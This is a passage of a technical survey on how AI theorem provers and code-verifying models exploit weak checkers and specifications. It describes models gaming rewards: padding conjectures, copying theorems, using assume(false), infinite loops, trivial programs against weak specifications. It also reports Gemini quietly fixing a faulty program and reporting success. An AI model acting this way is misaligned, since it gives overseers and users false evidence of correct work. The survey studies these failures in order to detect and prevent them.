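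A relatively small number of planted false theorems can be enough. With 100 of them and 32 attempts at each, a trick that works in 0.1% of attempts would set off at least one alarm about 96% of the time. This assumes that the model tries the trick as often on planted theorems as on real ones. In the same discussion, Jason Rute doubted that a language model would try to prove something blatantly false, and thought it more likely to attempt a less obviously false claim. Catching DeepSeek's trick might also have required planted theorems about finite sets, where a proof is more likely to go through cardinals.

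GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard each model that sets off an alarm and continue from one that did not, they may end up selecting models that avoid the planted theorems but still cheat elsewhere. Nobody in the discussion knew whether this would happen in practice. A safer response is to fix the checker and retrain from a point before the trick appeared.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends looking for such faults before training by testing the checker directly with many generated inputs. Its examples come from programming and tool use, but the approach would suit Lean pipelines too. Neither method can detect a weak formal statement, because the proof of a weak statement is valid.

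### A second model that reads the proof

People found the `apply?` fault by reading DeepSeek's proofs, so GasStationManager also suggested having a second language model read each accepted proof without access to Lean. In May 2025 he gave the faulty miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both pointed to the `apply?` line and judged the proof invalid.

He then gave both models a valid proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors (the squares of the primes from 2 to 31). Both understood the mathematics but could not follow a dense chain of tactics, and both wrongly rejected the proof. On the faulty proof, Thomas Zhu noticed that o3 had also invented some errors and that Claude had missed some real ones. Newer models would probably do better, and two proofs are too few to estimate error rates well.

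GasStationManager proposed training the reader with a proper scoring rule, which gives the reader its best expected score when it reports its true confidence. To apply such a rule, developers need to know which accepted proofs are bad. They could identify some by planting false theorems, since any accepted proof of a false theorem must be bad.

Developers could make the reader's approval a condition for reward, or they could use the reader's opinion only as an alert. Requiring approval would stop some false accepts, but it would also penalise valid proofs that the reader cannot follow. The prover might then learn what persuades the reader, as probably happened with ModernBERT. Using the opinion only as an alert would not train the prover to persuade the reader, but someone would have to investigate the alerts.

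### Strict checks during training

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding false accepts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available verification in the reward as well as in the final evaluation. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes stricter checks for another Lean prover, whose developers found nine tricks in proofs from a version of the model that had learned to cheat. They wrote a program that turns Lean code into a syntax tree and checks that the proof still matches the original problem. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a related system for writing verified programs. The system's audit can overrule the verifier, and rejects a program if the model has changed any part of the specification the program was supposed to meet.

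A check based on known tricks may miss a new one. SafeVerify and Comparator do not need a list of tricks, but they take longer. Rute suggested using a fast check during training and running slower ones occasionally and on all published results. This saves computing time, but training may reinforce a trick for many steps before a slower check detects it.

Time limits cause the opposite error, because they lead the checker to reject some valid proofs. Milikic and colleagues gave Lean ten minutes for each of 870 proofs that had exceeded a 60-second limit. Lean finished checking 797, and 463 of those (58%) were valid. Ordinary training would have counted the valid proofs as failures, so the prover would have learned to avoid some correct but slow arguments. That makes training less efficient, but it does not teach the prover to write false proofs.

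### Why a mistranslated problem can still teach

Some flaws in training data do less damage than a false accept, as the success of Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof shows. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts judged the final translation system correct on 60% of 50 Olympiad problems and 64% of 50 Putnam problems. Those tests don't give the exact error rate for the training set, but it must have contained many unfaithful statements.

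AlphaProof nevertheless improved steadily on problems that people had formalised. After training, it proved 27.9% of a held-out set of Putnam problems using two minutes of search per problem on a single AI chip. With much more compute, including further training on variants of each problem, it reached 56.1%. In 2024 it solved three problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, and together with a separate geometry system it reached a silver-medal score.

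Hubert and colleagues argue that a formal statement is useful for training "regardless of its fidelity" to the original problem. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement. When a translation error makes a statement false, a proof of its negation is still correct mathematics. The system then learns from the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, each consisting of a goal and a tactic that worked on it.

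The weak version of Goldbach's conjecture, in which 3 and 3 serve as the two primes for every even number, shows why this can work. Its proof uses `omega` to show that 3 + 3 − n = 0 whenever n is at least 6, which holds because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0. A prover that learns this fact about Lean's arithmetic can use it again in a correctly stated problem, even though it learns nothing about Goldbach's conjecture from the proof.

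When a checker accepts an invalid proof, the prover learns a trick in place of the step it most needed to learn. For example, if the checker accepts `apply?` as a proof of a ≤ b for arbitrary numbers, the prover learns to finish the goal with a combination of commands that proves nothing. The trick is useless anywhere the checker works properly. Other steps in the same proof may be sound, which could be one reason provers can tolerate some false accepts.

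AlphaProof also had safeguards against both problems. A separate run of Lean checked every proof and disproof it found, and another command confirmed that each used only the three standard axioms. The system stopped retrying statements it had disproved and gave low priority to those it could prove every time. A mistranslation that made a problem trivial therefore took up little of its training.

Training on valid proofs of bad statements can still reinforce unhelpful habits. A prover that often meets contradictory assumptions may learn to look for contradictions first. On well-stated problems, Lean will reject those attempts when there is no contradiction to find, so they are wasted. Hubert and colleagues show that AlphaProof could learn despite mistranslated statements, but they do not report a comparison run using only faithful ones, so their results do not show whether it would have learned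 faster without the mistranslations.

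## Trivial theorems in systems that set their own problems

AlphaProof learned from problems that people had written, but a prover can run out of useful ones long before it runs out of computing time. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the example of a training set of 100 known theorems and Goldbach's conjecture. A prover would improve until it could prove the 100 theorems and then stall, because no small improvement would bring Goldbach's conjecture within reach. To keep improving, it would need problems of intermediate difficulty, which a language model can invent.

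A system that invents its own problems can also earn rewards with little reasoning by choosing statements that fit the reward. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the statement is worth proving.

### A prover that writes its own exercises

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, trained one language model to play two roles. As the conjecturer it writes new theorem statements, and as the prover it tries to prove them. The conjecturer first practised on files from existing libraries such as Mathlib. Given a lemma and a theorem whose proof uses it, the model learned to write a later theorem from the same file that uses the same lemma. Training then repeated this loop:

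1. The conjecturer receives a theorem that the prover has already proved, the proof, and usually a lemma from that proof. It writes a related statement.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved statement in an existing collection.
3. The proof assistant checks the attempts, and the accepted proofs become training data for the prover.
4. The best conjectures become training data for the conjecturer.

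A conjecture counts as suitably hard if between one and eight of the 32 attempts succeed. A successful proof must also use the lemma from step 1, which keeps the conjecture related to its source. To remove conjectures that are long but shallow, Dong and Ma divide the length of the shortest accepted proof by the length of the statement, and discard the 20% with the lowest ratios. They also give more weight to conjectures that resemble the statements still unproved. In early experiments without this weighting, the conjecturer drifted towards algebraic manipulation even when the source theorem was about number theory.

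After 48 rounds in Lean, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, the system had proved 28.5% of the statements in Lean Workbook, up from the previous best of 13.2%. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements and found that 13 had no proof, so the system's share of the provable statements is higher than 28.5%.

The conjectures helped because they gave the prover far more successful proofs to learn from. At one stage of an experiment in Isabelle, the prover made 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements from the collection, and only 131 succeeded, whereas it proved at least 47% of the conjectures. In Lean, Dong and Ma retrained the final model with and without the proofs of conjectures. Including them raised its score from 58.3% to 61.2% on miniF2F and from 17.4% to 19.5% on ProofNet, with 128 attempts per problem. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the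 length filter.

A conjecture can be useful for training without being interesting. Dong and Ma hand-picked three conjectures from the last round to show their quality. For one of them, the conjecturer started from the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1 and produced the claim that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the new theorem is weaker than the original. Dong and Ma acknowledge that the statement is unusual and the bound is loose, but suggest that the conjecture may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

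### How padding makes an easy theorem hard

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a similar system long enough to see its conjectures deteriorate. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and a fixed set of 3,323 machine-translated problems. For each unsolved problem, a conjecturer wrote a simpler, related theorem, and the prover made eight attempts at it. The conjecture's reward was the share of attempts that failed, except that it was zero if every attempt failed or if the conjecture was among the easiest 30% in its batch.

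The reward is meant to favour problems just within the prover's ability, but a conjecturer can also earn it by padding an easy theorem. If the prover always succeeds on x² + y² ≥ 2xy, that theorem earns nothing. But the conjecturer can join it to seven false claims with "or". The whole statement is still true, but the prover has to pick the right part to prove. If it picks at random, it succeeds one time in eight, and the conjecture earns about 7/8. The prover practises finding the true claim in a list but learns no new mathematics.

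Dong and Ma's length filter would give this statement a low ratio, since it is long and has a short proof. But the filter removes a fixed fifth of the conjectures, so if the conjecturer pads all of them, most will still pass.

When Bailey and colleagues used only the difficulty reward, the share of conjectures with "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with under 10% of the original problems. Conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. The prover had many more solvable conjectures to train on than in the full system but solved fewer of the original problems.

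The full system has a judge called the Guide, which is another copy of the same model. The Guide rates each conjecture on its relevance to the unsolved problem, whether it has unnecessary assumptions, and how complicated its conclusion is. A conjecture whose conclusion joins several unrelated claims with "or" gets a total score of 0. The training program multiplies the Guide's score by the difficulty reward, so a conjecture has to do well on both.

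With the Guide, the conjectures stayed about as short as the original problems and used "or" about as often. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after reading bad conjectures from a test run, so this is partly by design. The number of original problems solved is a better test. The system with the Guide stayed ahead throughout training, and fitted curves suggest that it would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. This 1.6-point gain is small, given that Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

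Even with the padding, self-play did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. It gave no advantage when the conjecturer wrote theorems without seeing an unsolved problem. A conjecturer with no further training helped somewhat, but the prover soon mastered the kinds of problem that conjecturer could write.

*CompassPlay* (2026) used the same 3,323 problems, but its conjecturer had a different reward and started from theorems that the prover had already proved. A conjecture scored well if training on its proof would change the prover in much the same way as training on the original theorem's proof. The easiest way to score well is to copy the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible conjectures were close copies, and an earlier check found that 77.5% were identical to the original apart from names and spacing.

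Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording had changed kept the copying rate below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. After 150 rounds, the system had solved 2,031 problems, compared with 2,010 under a plain difficulty reward. It had reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. A reward for new wording alone did worse than the difficulty reward. Each version had only one run, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance.

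### Why a generator may need to produce trivia

Better rewards can reduce the number of trivial theorems, but Li, Han and colleagues prove in *Flood and Harvest* (2026) that in some circumstances no generator can avoid them without missing valuable mathematics. As an example of what a checker accepts, they wrote a short script that produced and verified an identity that involves the golden ratio, the gamma function and the Riemann zeta function but simplifies to 1 + 1 = 2.

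Their model contains three nested collections of statements. The smallest is the literature, which consists of the valuable statements that people have written down. The next contains all valuable statements, recorded or not, and the largest contains everything the checker accepts. The generator produces one new statement per round. It can query the checker about any statement, and it receives the literature one entry at a time, in an order it does not control.

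The checker lets the generator avoid false statements, but its results don't depend on whether a valid statement is valuable. A generator that uses the checker to explore widely will therefore err by producing trivial statements instead of false ones.

Numbers can stand in for statements in a small example. Suppose every whole number is valid and the literature lists 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on. There are two possibilities:

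- Only the listed numbers are valuable.
- All even numbers are valuable, and the literature will never mention 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on.

The generator receives the same list whether 0, 4, 8 and so on are valuable or trivial, so it must behave the same way in both cases. Suppose its designer wants it to produce only finitely many trivial statements in either case. If those numbers are trivial, the generator must eventually stop producing them. It will then also stop if they are valuable, and miss almost all of the unrecorded half of the valuable numbers. It gets no credit for repeating numbers the literature has already listed, and in the worst case the literature lists half of the recorded numbers first. The generator then gets credit for only a quarter of the valuable numbers.

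Without that limit, the generator can try an unlisted even number in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and spend the other rounds on the listed kind. It will eventually produce every unlisted even number, which raises its coverage to three quarters if all even numbers are valuable. If they are not, it will produce trivia forever, but at most 1,000 times in the first million rounds. In general, if the literature contains a share α of what is valuable, the best guaranteed coverage is α/2 when only finitely many trivial statements are allowed and 1 − α/2 when infinitely many are.

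Li and colleagues stress that this is an asymptotic result about guarantees and does not measure any deployed system. It describes an endless run, so it does not predict how many of a prover's first million theorems will be trivial. The exact figures apply to a constructed family of examples, and nobody knows α for real mathematics. The worst case also requires that the literature give no hint about which possibility is true, whereas real papers discuss open problems and explain why results matter.

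The theorem therefore does little to justify a conjecturer that produces mostly trivial results, since their share of the output can shrink toward zero. Li and colleagues suggest archiving everything a system generates and publishing a filtered selection, which requires some way to recognise valuable results.

### Measuring whether a theorem is worth having

**Solve rate** is the easiest measure to obtain because training already produces it. But it depends on the prover as well as the theorem, so a theorem can stop being hard after another round of training or an improvement to `grind`. Padding a theorem with "or" lowers its solve rate without adding value. A theorem with contradictory assumptions can also look suitably difficult if the contradiction is hard to find. Bailey and colleagues did not screen for such theorems when they removed unprovable problems from their set. Their instructions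 to GPT-5 mini classed such problems as solvable, which is logically correct.

**Proof length after simplification** is harder to inflate. A tool like Gu and colleagues' proof shortener would remove repeated steps and many detours. But joining ten unrelated exercises with "and" still makes a theorem that needs ten proofs. Dividing by the length of the statement, as Dong and Ma do, corrects for this but favours short statements with tedious proofs, such as a claim about the ten-thousandth decimal digit of √2. The measure can also undervalue good theorems, because a deep result has a one-line proof if Mathlib already contains something close to it.

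*Proof Perplexity* (2026) proposes a probabilistic measure that compares a proof's arguments with those in Mathlib, and applies it to Claude's proof about the zeros of the zeta function. Comparing a proof with a library can help separate new arguments from familiar ones, but an unfamiliar argument may still be pointless. For example, the detour through cardinals in DeepSeek's faulty proofs was also unusual.

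**Reuse in later proofs** seems closer to what mathematicians want from a lemma. Yet Dong and Ma had to limit how often any one lemma appeared in the conjecturer's prompts, because a few came up far too often. One was `sq_nonneg`, which states that squares are never negative. It is extremely useful but hardly a discovery. In self-play, a system could also raise its reuse count by inventing theorems that need its earlier trivial ones. Conversely, a theorem that completes a long project may have few later uses.

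Bailey and colleagues looked for a more direct sign that the conjectures were useful, and found that as the prover came closer to solving an original problem, it trained on more of the conjectures written for that problem. This is consistent with the conjectures helping, but a prover improving for other reasons would also solve more of them.

**Human judgement** is the only one of these measures that assesses value directly. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) aims to learn what mathematicians find interesting so that discovery systems can select for it. People can still be wrong, especially if a statement resembles important work or contains famous functions, and they cannot read 3.6 million conjectures. If a language model judges in their place, the conjecturer may learn to write whatever that model rates highly. Bailey and colleagues kept their Guide fixed during training, but think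 that harder problems will require training the Guide too. They suggest training it to favour conjectures that were soon followed by a solution to the original problem, though the prover might have found some of those solutions anyway.

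## Programs proved correct against empty or weak specifications

A correctness proof shows that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what the program should do. If the specification leaves out a requirement, a language model can write a useless program and a valid proof that it meets the specification.

### How a program verifier works

A specification usually has a precondition, which states what must be true of the inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must then be true of the output. In Dafny, `requires` introduces the precondition and `ensures` introduces the postcondition. The programmer may also add hints, such as facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. Dafny's SMT solver then tries to prove that the program meets its specification on every input that satisfies the precondition. Verus does the same for Rust programs. In Lean, the program is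 a function, the specification is part of a theorem about it, and the model has to write the proof.

*SpecRL* (2026) gives the example of a Dafny method, `Max`, that finds the largest number in an array of natural numbers. Its precondition is that the array is not empty, and its postcondition is that the result is at least as large as every element. A method that returned the sum of the array would also satisfy this specification, because the postcondition does not require the result to be in the array.

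### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Here is a sorting routine in Dafny whose specification requires only that the output be sorted:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition says that no element of b is larger than a later one. An empty list has no elements to compare, so Dafny accepts the method, which returns an empty list whatever the input. Stronger postconditions rule this out, but some of them allow other wrong answers. For the input [3, 1, 3]:

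| The output must be sorted and have | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| no other property | [] |
| the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| the same set of elements as the input | [1, 3] |
| the same elements, each the same number of times | none |

The last version adds one more line of Dafny, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. A multiset records how often each element occurs but ignores the order. Only one sorted list of integers has the same multiset as the input, so every program that verifies against this version gives the right answer, though it may be very slow.

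### Routes to an empty success

A weak postcondition is one of several ways for a useless program to verify:

- **An impossible precondition.** If `Sort` requires a list with fewer than 0 elements, there are no inputs to check and any program passes, just as any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions. Other code that calls `Sort` would have to prove the precondition, which exposes the fault. But most benchmark problems are single functions that nothing calls.
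- **A postcondition that is always true.** The bluntest form is `ensures true`.
- **An assumption without a proof.** The command `assume false` lets the verifier derive anything that follows it, much like `sorry` in Lean. A false lemma that the verifier takes on trust can have the same effect and is harder to spot.
- **A specification that copies the code.** If the postcondition says that the output equals f(x), and the file defines f as a function that can run, the program can simply call f.

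A program that copies a correct specification is also correct, so the copying doesn't harm the program's user. It is a problem only when a benchmark or training run uses the program as evidence that the model can design an algorithm.

### A system that imitated its own tricks

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes an early system that ran into several of these problems. The system used Llama 3.1 70B to translate 562 Dafny programs into Verus, a language with few existing examples. The model also translated the specifications, so it could make its own task easier. Accepted translations were added to a pool of examples for later prompts, so a trick in one could be copied into later translations even though the model's weights never changed.

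A translation that passed the verifier had to pass three more filters to enter the pool:

1. A set of rules rejected known tricks such as `assume(false)` and trivial preconditions.
2. A language model compared the translation with the Dafny original.
3. A language model tried to satisfy the specification with a very simple program, such as one that returns an empty array. If it succeeded, the system discarded the translation.

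The third filter would catch the faulty specification of `Sort`. It can also reject a good specification of a simple task, but this matters little if the system can generate more examples.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the filters by removing them and running the system on 100 programs. At first only one translation used `assume(false)`, but soon every new one did. When they blocked that command, the system began using trivial specifications and a rarely used setting that permits infinite loops. A program that never finishes meets every postcondition, because it never produces an output that could be wrong.

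With the filters, the system translated about 45% of the programs. With these translations as examples, Llama solved 32.9% of 85 functions in a Verus version of the HumanEval programming benchmark, up from 11.8%. People wrote the benchmark's specifications, so the model could not have weakened them.

### Weak specifications in a large benchmark

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, many of them machine translations, to test "vericoding", their name for generating verified programs from formal specifications. For most tasks, they gave each of nine language models five attempts, with the verifier's error messages after each failure. Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the main Lean tasks.

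A script rejected answers that contained `sorry` or `assume(false)`, and the models could not edit the specifications. Bursuc and colleagues also checked for a subtler trick, in which a model opens a comment in one part of its answer and closes it in another to comment out the specification in between, but no model tried it.

Bursuc and colleagues then read five successful answers for each combination of language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. They argue that these are still valid tasks, "just different tasks than originally intended". That is reasonable for comparing provers, but roughly a quarter of the successes they inspected did not solve the original problem. The sample weighted small and large sources equally, so this rate cannot simply be subtracted from the headline scores.

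One set of 4,006 Lean tasks was reported separately because its specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. At least one model solved 41.8% of these tasks, compared with 27% for the main Lean set.

### Training on a program verifier's verdict

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT thesis, used Dafny's verdict to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The 618 training problems came from the vericoding benchmark, which had adapted them from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if the model had changed the specification or used a command such as `assume false`.

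The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 during training. Tan then read the model's answers to five of those problems, logged throughout training, and found that many were very short. One problem, about packing cowbells, had a postcondition that required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. Another asked for the area of a farm left after removing paths. Its specification included a function that computed the answer, ab − a − b + 1, and the model called that function.

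The cowbell and farm programs both earned the full reward, although only the farm program is correct. The ban on changing specifications had no effect on either, because the model had not changed their specifications. Tan also defines a "strict success" as a program that verifies with its specification intact and without forbidden commands, a definition that includes the program that returns 0.

For the next run, Tan used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate all 2,334 Dafny problems in the vericoding benchmark on difficulty, how well the specification matched the task, and how much of the solution it revealed. Of these, 1,149 passed, including 196 of the 677 from APPS. On held-out problems from the new set, the reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Loopholes may not account for all of the difference from the original 0.581, because the filter also removed easy problems and the new set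 included material from other sources.

In a third experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model could make up to four attempts at each problem and see the verifier's error messages between attempts. Training raised the share of held-out problems it solved from 5.4% to 31.1%. Real progress therefore seems possible with this kind of reward, though the filter had not removed all the leakage.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* uses an audit to reject programs with altered specifications. The audit examines the finished program rather than the model's written reasoning, on the grounds that models can learn to hide their hacking. Such an audit does not help if the specification was weak from the start, as Tan's first run showed.

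### A specification written to prevent copying

A year before Tan's thesis, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from copying code out of specifications. Their benchmark, *CLEVER*, has 161 Lean problems adapted from HumanEval, with handwritten specifications that each took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review.

One problem is to decide whether a list reads the same in both directions and has a sum of at most w. A direct specification says that the answer is "true" exactly when both conditions hold. GPT-4o copied this into its program, and the proof was then trivial. To prevent that, Thakur and colleagues give a version with four separate conditions:

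- If the answer is "true", the list is a palindrome.
- If the answer is "true", the sum is at most w.
- If the list is not a palindrome, the answer is not "true".
- If the sum is more than w, the answer is not "true".

GPT-4o did not copy this version, and its proof failed. But the last two conditions only restate the first two, and none of the four requires the answer "true", so a program that always answers "false" meets them all. Thakur and colleagues chose this example to show how to write a specification, but they made the specification too weak when they removed the leak.

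### Testing with mutated programs

One way to find such faults is to damage a correct program, creating what programmers call a mutant, and check whether the verifier still accepts it. For the palindrome problem, a mutant that always returns "false" would pass verification, revealing the gap in the specification.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) automates mutation testing for Dafny, using 40 kinds of program change, some taken from real bug fixes. The tool ran on 794 programs. A manual review of some of the mutants that still verified found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

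A mutant can survive even when the specification is strong, because some changes don't affect what a program does. Mutants can also fail to reveal a gap in a weak specification. If a mutation reverses a comparison in a correct sorting program, the program sorts in descending order, and even the weak specification of `Sort` rejects it. To reveal the gap, a mutant must drop, repeat or replace elements.

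A mutant may also fail verification because the hints in the program no longer fit the changed code, even though the specification would allow the mutant's output. Because a failed proof can reflect a limit of the verifier, *DafnyCert* (2026) looks for separate evidence that a specification is weak, to distinguish it from a strong one for which the verifier could not complete the proof.

Mutation testing cannot detect leakage. A specification that copies the code rejects every mutant that behaves differently, so it gets a perfect score even if the original program was wrong and the specification copied the mistake.

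### Testing with inputs and outputs

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) checks specifications against examples of right and wrong behaviour. The benchmark has 189 Lean problems, each typically with 5 valid examples and 12 invalid ones made by altering the valid ones. A good specification should allow the valid examples and exclude the invalid ones.

In one problem, the program removes the element at position k from an array, counting from 0. The correct precondition is that k is less than the array's size. If a model writes "less than the size minus 1", a valid example that removes the last element of a five-element array exposes the mistake, because the precondition rejects k = 4. If the model writes "less than the size plus 1", an invalid example with k = 5 exposes the mistake, because the precondition accepts it. For the postcondition, one invalid example removes the 3 from [1, 2,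 3, 4, 5] but returns [1, 2, 4], which is also missing the 5.

These tests are easy to run and need no proof, but they can miss any fault the examples do not cover. If the only invalid outputs tested for sorting [3, 1, 3] are [3, 3, 1] and [1, 3], a specification that requires only a sorted list of the right length will pass, although it allows [0, 0, 0]. Ye and colleagues first try to prove that a model's specification matches the reference. If that fails and all the tests pass, they record only that the two might match.

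By this measure, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct specifications for 52.3% of the problems on the first attempt and correct programs for 72.6%, but it proved only 4.9% of the programs correct. Models now prove far more, so faulty specifications have a larger effect on scores.

### Testing against a hidden reference

CLEVER has the strictest test. The model must write a specification from an English description, without seeing the reference specification, and then prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification. In 2025, no model did all of this for more than one of the 161 problems.

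*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best result was 59 of 161. The agents also found that 80 of the reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. An earlier search that tested the specifications with generated inputs had flagged only 18 problems.

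In 15 cases, the specification used "and" where it should have used "if". Suppose a specification should require that if a list is not empty, the result is its largest element. Written with "and", it requires that the list is not empty and that the result is its largest element, so no program can satisfy it for an empty list.

Such a mistake can also defeat the equivalence test, which requires a proof that a program meets one specification exactly when it meets the other. If no program can meet either, the theorem is true however much the two specifications differ. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring, for each specification, a sample program that provably meets it, which would rule out such proofs.

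The test also rejects defensible specifications. On the 80 problems with sound references, Claude wrote a defensible specification for 78 but proved only 65 equivalent to the reference. Most of the others were based on a different interpretation of the English description, often of how to treat unusual inputs. Claude judged which of its specifications were defensible, though the researchers inspected those judgements.

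Proving programs correct did not reliably expose the faulty reference specifications either. When Claude tried to write and verify programs against them, it reported a fault in 44 cases, but in 34 others it proved a program correct against the faulty specification.

### Is a specification easier to check than a program?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. The hope is that people will write and review a short specification, and a model will write the program and a proof that nobody needs to read. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several but complains that many papers claim too much for it.

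*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (2026), part of a blog post by specialists in formal methods, argues against relying on a proof when its author may be trying to cheat. A model can make a proof trivial by defining a concept wrongly, or it can verify a simplified copy of the program instead of the original. The writers once gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to test the program. Gemini corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it had passed.

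The post also questions whether specifications stay short. A C program depends on a compiler and a processor, and a program that controls a nuclear reactor depends on the reactor's physics. A specification that covers these things may be as hard to review as the code. The post is less convincing when it warns that a model could use the axiom of choice to make a verified program impossible to run. Lean normally refuses to compile a program that needs that axiom to compute its result, and using it only in the proof does no harm.

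One commenter replied that Lean's weaknesses come from a lack of effort rather than a fundamental difficulty, and later pointed to Comparator as the kind of tool that was missing. The commenter writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are accidental. This protects well against a model that weakens the statements it has to prove, but not against accidental mistakes, which a model trained on the verifier's results may also learn to exploit.

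Specifications are usually shorter than programs, at least for small tasks. In VERINA the median specification has 4 lines and the median program has 9, although the longest specification (62 lines) is longer than the longest program (38 lines). A short specification is quicker to read but not necessarily easier to get right. About half of CLEVER's specifications were wrong, even though they were short and people had written and reviewed them.

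The optimists' best example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Its developers wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, then proved in Isabelle that the C code conforms to it, using a more detailed specification as an intermediate step. The original proof took about 20 person-years, and its scripts are roughly 200,000 lines long. A reader can learn what the developers proved by studying the abstract specification, without reading the scripts, because Isabelle checks them. Careful review is also easier to justify for a kernel that people will use for years than for one of 12,504 benchmark problems.

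Language models can do some of the proof work without changing the specification. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on existing seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 theorems whose proofs they had held back. It proved 51.67% of them. The theorem statements came from seL4's developers, so the model could not succeed by proving something easier.
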